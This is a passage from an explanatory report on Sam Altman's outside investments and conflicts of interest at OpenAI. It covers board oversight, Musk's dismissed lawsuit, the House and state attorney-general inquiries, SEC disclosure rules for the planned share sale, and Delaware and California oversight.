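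That leaves the independent directors, who have authority over Altman but no staff of their own. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk that a nonprofit's board oversees its managers and does not do their work, Piedmont Exedra reported. Evaluating the chief executive is one of the board's main duties. Directors who spend five hours a week on OpenAI can't and shouldn't negotiate its power contracts themselves.

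The board could instead hire an outside engineer, banker or lawyer for each large deal involving an Altman company, and have a senior OpenAI lawyer report directly to the Audit Committee on conflicts. To protect that lawyer, only the board should have the power to dismiss them or cut their pay. These measures would cost little compared with contracts worth billions of dollars. For minor deals, such as a subscription to Lattice's staff-management software, a short written approval from the committee would be enough.

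The board has since gained directors with relevant experience. In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two listed banking groups, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Banks have to monitor their employees' personal investments closely, so both men should know how an effective monitoring system works.

### What listed companies usually require

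Few large listed companies would let a chief executive keep a portfolio like Altman's. Their boards generally stop top executives from taking significant stakes in outside businesses, especially suppliers, customers and competitors. Many codes of conduct require approval for a holding above a set size, often 1% of the other company. Under a 1% rule, Altman would need approval for his 31% stake in Helion but not for his 0.04% stake in Cerebras.

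Listed companies also tie a chief executive's fortune to the company by paying him partly in shares and usually requiring him to keep stock worth several times his salary. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he has almost nothing to offset his outside stakes.

A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest. Only the board or one of its committees can grant an executive an exception to the code, and the company must promptly disclose any exception. Independent directors must also review related-party transactions in advance. If OpenAI lists on the exchange, it will have to publish at least the main rules it now keeps private, and an exception that let Altman negotiate with a company he partly owned could become public within days.

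These practices have exceptions. Musk has run Tesla and SpaceX together for many years, and Tesla's shareholders have mostly accepted it. But they could read about his other companies in Tesla's filings and sell their shares if they objected. The charity that controls OpenAI can't do the same, and the public it is meant to benefit owns no shares.

OpenAI could ask Altman to sell his stakes in its suppliers, but he would struggle to sell a third of Helion quickly without depressing the price. He could move the shares into a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they buy or sell. That works well for ordinary listed shares, which the trustee can soon replace. It would do little about his conflict over Helion, because he would know he had put those shares in and would read in the news if the trustee sold such a large stake. A ban on new deals between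 OpenAI and any company in which he holds more than a few per cent would be simpler. It would do OpenAI little harm unless Helion delivers power, in which case OpenAI would lose a lot by being unable to sign a new deal for it.

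## The lawsuit, Congress and the state attorneys general

Elon Musk, a committee of Congress and ten state attorneys general have all challenged Altman over his outside investments. None of them has obtained a ruling on whether he misused his position. Musk got furthest, because Altman testified under oath in his lawsuit, but the court ruled that Musk had filed too late and dismissed it. The attorneys general took their complaint to the SEC, which can make OpenAI disclose more before it sells shares to the public.

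### What Musk accused Altman of

Musk sued Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in a federal court in California on 5 August 2024, and later added Microsoft. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A breach of charitable trust is the use of money given for a charitable purpose for something else by the people who control it. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of shifting it to moneymaking without his knowledge.

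In his complaint, Musk also accused Altman of self-dealing by directing OpenAI towards deals with Helion and other companies Altman partly owned, according to Wieder's Los Angeles Times article, *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. But neither of the two claims depended on those deals, so Musk could have won even if Altman had owned no outside shares, provided that OpenAI's move into business had broken a promise to its donors.

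The remedies Musk sought also had little to do with Helion. He asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and OpenAI's full return to nonprofit status. If a judge found that OpenAI had made an unfair contract with one of Altman's companies, the usual remedy would be to cancel the contract or make Altman hand over his profit.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI also says that Musk knew of the for-profit plan, supported it and asked for sole control.

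Musk had his own interest in the outcome. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. A court order removing Altman and turning OpenAI back into a nonprofit would have badly damaged a competitor. Altman accused him of suing for that reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's interest is a reason to discount his opinion of Altman, but much less of a reason to discount the documents and sworn answers his lawyers obtained.

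### How Musk's lawyers used the investments

At the trial, Musk's lawyers used Altman's investments mainly to attack his credibility. Much of the case depended on what a few people had told each other years earlier, so the jurors had to decide whom to believe. If Altman had not been fully frank with senators and his own directors about money, the jurors might doubt his account of what he had told Musk. In closing arguments on 14 May 2026, Musk's lawyer again attacked Altman's credibility, while OpenAI's lawyer said Musk was trying to hurt a competitor, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024).

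The investments also helped Musk's side suggest a possible motive for Altman. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, so it wasn't obvious what he would gain from turning a charity into a business. But he had invested in companies that might sell to a much larger OpenAI. This explanation fits recent years better than 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, because almost all the deals came later.

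Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Infinity Compliance reposted as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Taylor could speak only for the period since he joined the board in late 2023.

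The trial revealed more about these investments than any other proceeding has. But neither side had to show what a fair price for Reddit's data or Helion's electricity would have been, and a court would need that evidence to decide whether Altman had enriched himself at OpenAI's expense.

### The dismissal

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their finding was advisory, because judges decide claims like his. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case, saying a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

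The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman had broken a promise or enriched himself, so OpenAI won the case without the court clearing him of self-dealing.

The verdict also has little bearing on whether someone else could sue over a particular deal. OpenAI had argued that any harm Musk complained of happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI made its agreements with Reddit and Helion in 2024 and with Cerebras in 2025. Anyone with the right to challenge one of those contracts would have a separate time limit, starting much later.

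Musk said the judge and jury had ruled on a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said he was appealing because the decision would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. If Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, in which he would still have to prove his accusations.

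### The House inquiry

On 8 May 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman as part of the committee's inquiry into whether nonprofits' money is inflating start-ups' valuations. The inquiry could lead to new laws on conflicts of interest and audits.

Comer asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another officer responsible for the audit committee, and for documents going back to 2015, both by 22 May. He did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that he had.

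OpenAI could legally refuse, because the letter was a request. The committee could then issue a subpoena, and the House could vote to hold anyone who defied it in contempt. The committee can publish what it learns and propose laws, but it can't cancel a contract, fine Altman or remove him.

The documents Comer requested would resolve several open questions about Altman's recusals. He asked for every version of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, including the unpublished one, and everything relating to the audit committee, which should include the dates Altman disclosed each stake.

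The evidence for Comer's suspicion about charitable money is weaker. The main example in the House Oversight Committee's letter is a proposed $500 million investment in Helion, which OpenAI turned down. The money would have come from OpenAI's business, which is funded by investors and customers, not from donations. The charity would still have borne part of any loss, because it owns about 26% of the business. If OpenAI had overpaid by $270 million, as Helion's next funding round roughly implies, the charity's share of the loss would have been about $70 million.

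OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wieder's request for comment. It is unclear whether it gave the briefing or sent any documents.

The inquiry may end soon. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Comer will lose the chairmanship when they take control in January 2027. House investigations lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairman would have to restart this one. Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, received a copy of Comer's letter. Democrats might see the inquiry as a favour to Musk and drop it, or they might widen it to cover dealings that Republicans had less interest in examining.

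### The attorneys general and the "forced buyers"

On 12 May ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to examine OpenAI's share sale closely. The other nine represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia attorney general's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The Journal counted only six signatories on the copy of the letter it saw, and other outlets repeated that number.

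The attorneys general wrote that Altman "has a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They relied on the Journal's reporting about Helion and similar deals and are not known to have done their own investigation. The reporting supports the charge of conflicts, but self-dealing is hard to show with an investment that OpenAI refused to make.

Knudsen and his colleagues also said that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Many pension funds invest through index funds, which buy every company on a list, usually in proportion to its market value. Once OpenAI joins the list, an index fund has to buy its shares, whatever the fund's managers think of Altman.

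Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion in an index fund that tracks companies worth $60 trillion in total. If the index counted all of OpenAI, at a value of $850 billion, the pension fund would own about $142 million of OpenAI stock. The real figure would probably be much lower at first, because many indexes count only the shares that the public can trade.

If OpenAI were to overpay one of Altman's companies by $270 million, the pension fund's share of the loss would be about $45,000, which is too small to be the "enormous financial risk" that the attorneys general described. Their argument is stronger if they mean the risk of a scandal. If a scandal cut OpenAI's share price by a tenth, the same pension fund would lose about $14 million.

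"Forced" is also a little strong, because pension trustees choose to use index funds and could pick one that leaves out OpenAI, though that may cost more. But investors who dislike a company's management can normally decline to buy its shares. Index investors give up that protection, so they depend more than others on the company's board and on regulators.

### Political and commercial motives

The Journal noted that Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project that targeted nonprofits accused of fraud. Comer wrote to Altman while Musk was fighting him in court. The attorneys general sent their letter four days later, on the day Musk's lawyer showed the court the list of Altman's holdings. Critics of Musk say he and other competitors are trying to turn regulators and the public against OpenAI.

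Meta, another OpenAI competitor, went to officials before Musk did. In December 2024 it urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, according to The Markup (2025). *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*, an article on the left-leaning site Raw Story, accuses Republicans of pursuing Altman while ignoring foreign money that went to the Trump family's businesses.

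Altman is also an ally of President Trump and gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, so party loyalty doesn't fully explain the letters. Some of OpenAI's critics outside the Republican Party have made similar demands. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's charitable obligations, argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) that the SEC must make sure investors know about the company's unusual governance and conflicts of interest.

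Several of the attorneys general had other disputes with OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman personally in June 2026, treating ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web (2026). Eight of the ten states later joined a letter telling OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to a hacking incident, according to a statement from the Iowa Attorney General. A separate multistate investigation into harm to users began that June. None of these actions concerns Altman's investments, so they add nothing to the evidence of self-dealing.

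OpenAI could still answer a question that may have been asked out of hostility. Altman has confirmed under oath that he owns about a third of Helion and took part in the Reddit talks. Those facts would matter to a shareholder even if every official who raised them wanted to help Musk.

### What the SEC can require

The attorneys general wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" once OpenAI is public, which is more than the SEC can normally deliver. The SEC judges whether a company has told investors the truth and leaves investors to decide whether the company is well run. A company can lawfully sell shares while its chief executive has large conflicts of interest, provided it discloses them properly.

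The attorneys general also want OpenAI's filings to cover conflicts of interest, executives' transactions and other material relationships, and they asked for more about Altman's dismissal in 2023. This request is well within the SEC's power. Its staff read a draft S-1, send the company questions and can delay the share sale until they get adequate answers. The correspondence usually becomes public afterwards, so readers may then learn how hard the staff pressed OpenAI about Altman.

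The SEC has not announced any inquiry into Altman's investments, but it rarely confirms inquiries, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors around the time of Altman's dismissal. The agency has published no result.

### The unpublished S-1

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the S-1 it filed confidentially six months earlier, so the information in it about Altman is still private. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted him in September as saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is also trying to raise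 up to $20 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Large investors in a private round can ask about Altman's interests before they commit money, but the public can't see the answers.

JPMorgan, one of the three banks leading the share sale, also lends to Altman and holds some of his start-up shares as security. The banks that sell a company's shares are supposed to check what it tells investors. Large banks lend to many founders and keep that lending separate from their work selling shares, so this is a fairly ordinary conflict. OpenAI should still disclose it, because JPMorgan will help check statements about investments that Altman may have pledged to it.

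The best-known figure connected with the filing, $665 billion, is far more than OpenAI is spending with companies Altman is known to partly own. The largest contract with one of them, for computing from Cerebras, is worth a little over $20 billion, or about 3% of that total. The figure is easy to misread because the headline of Chang's article put a "US$665bn spending web" beside "Altman conflict risks".

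Most of OpenAI's spending goes on computing, and some of that money goes to its own investors. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it owned about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI will have to report such payments as related-party transactions because Microsoft owns more than 5% of it. These payments create a conflict of interest for Microsoft, which could use its influence as a shareholder to charge OpenAI more. Altman is not known to have a significant stake in Microsoft and gains nothing obvious if OpenAI overpays it.

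A single total for related-party transactions could therefore be very large and reveal almost nothing about Altman. It could also omit some deals that involve him. The table applies the SEC's disclosure rule to four cases, using publicly known stakes.

| OpenAI's deal | Person or company with an interest | Must OpenAI disclose it as a related-party transaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing from Microsoft | Microsoft, with about 27% of OpenAI | Yes |
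| Right to buy power from Helion | Altman, with about 31% of Helion | Probably |
| Investment in Merge Labs | Altman, a co-founder and director with no reported equity | Perhaps not, if he has no other interest in Merge |
| Computing from Cerebras | Altman, with about 0.04% of Cerebras, and Brockman | Probably not |

SoftBank is harder to classify because it is a large investor in OpenAI and also invested in Helion at Altman's request. OpenAI could list its payments to SoftBank correctly without telling investors about that request. To show how Altman's interests overlap with OpenAI's, the S-1 will need to describe such favours as well as list payments.

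The table of shareholders in the S-1 may not show Altman's small interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator either. The table will count shares that he can vote or sell, and he probably can't do either with that interest. OpenAI could voluntarily disclose its size, which would settle what "tiny" means. An S-1 must also describe the main risks to the business, and OpenAI's lawyers are very likely to include Altman's investments there.

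New shareholders will depend heavily on these disclosures. Under Delaware law, a shareholder generally can't sue on a company's behalf over a deal it made before he bought his shares, so someone who buys OpenAI stock in 2027 couldn't normally challenge the 2024 agreement with Reddit. He could sue if the S-1 misled him about something important, and he usually wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive him.

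### Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more power to act on Altman's conflicts of interest than the ten who wrote to the SEC, because they supervise the charity that controls OpenAI. They can demand the charity's records and ask a court to remove directors or recover money the charity has lost. They also had a rare chance to set conditions when OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025.

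In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and own a large part of it. Both attorneys general allowed the reorganisation in October. Their main conditions protect the charity's control and its say over safety, and none of them addresses Altman's investments.

One condition set by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, could still matter for Altman's conflicts. She required the charity to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not also sit on the company's board. Until then, the same people could approve a deal with Helion for the company and then judge its fairness for the charity. Two separate directors could at least question the deal without criticising their own decision, though they would be a small minority on the charity's board.

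Jennings also required OpenAI to tell her in advance about significant changes to its governance. An ordinary contract with one of Altman's companies would not count as such a change, so she would have to ask to learn of it. Neither she nor California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry into Altman's investments. Either could ask for the audit committee's minutes without waiting for Congress or the share sale.
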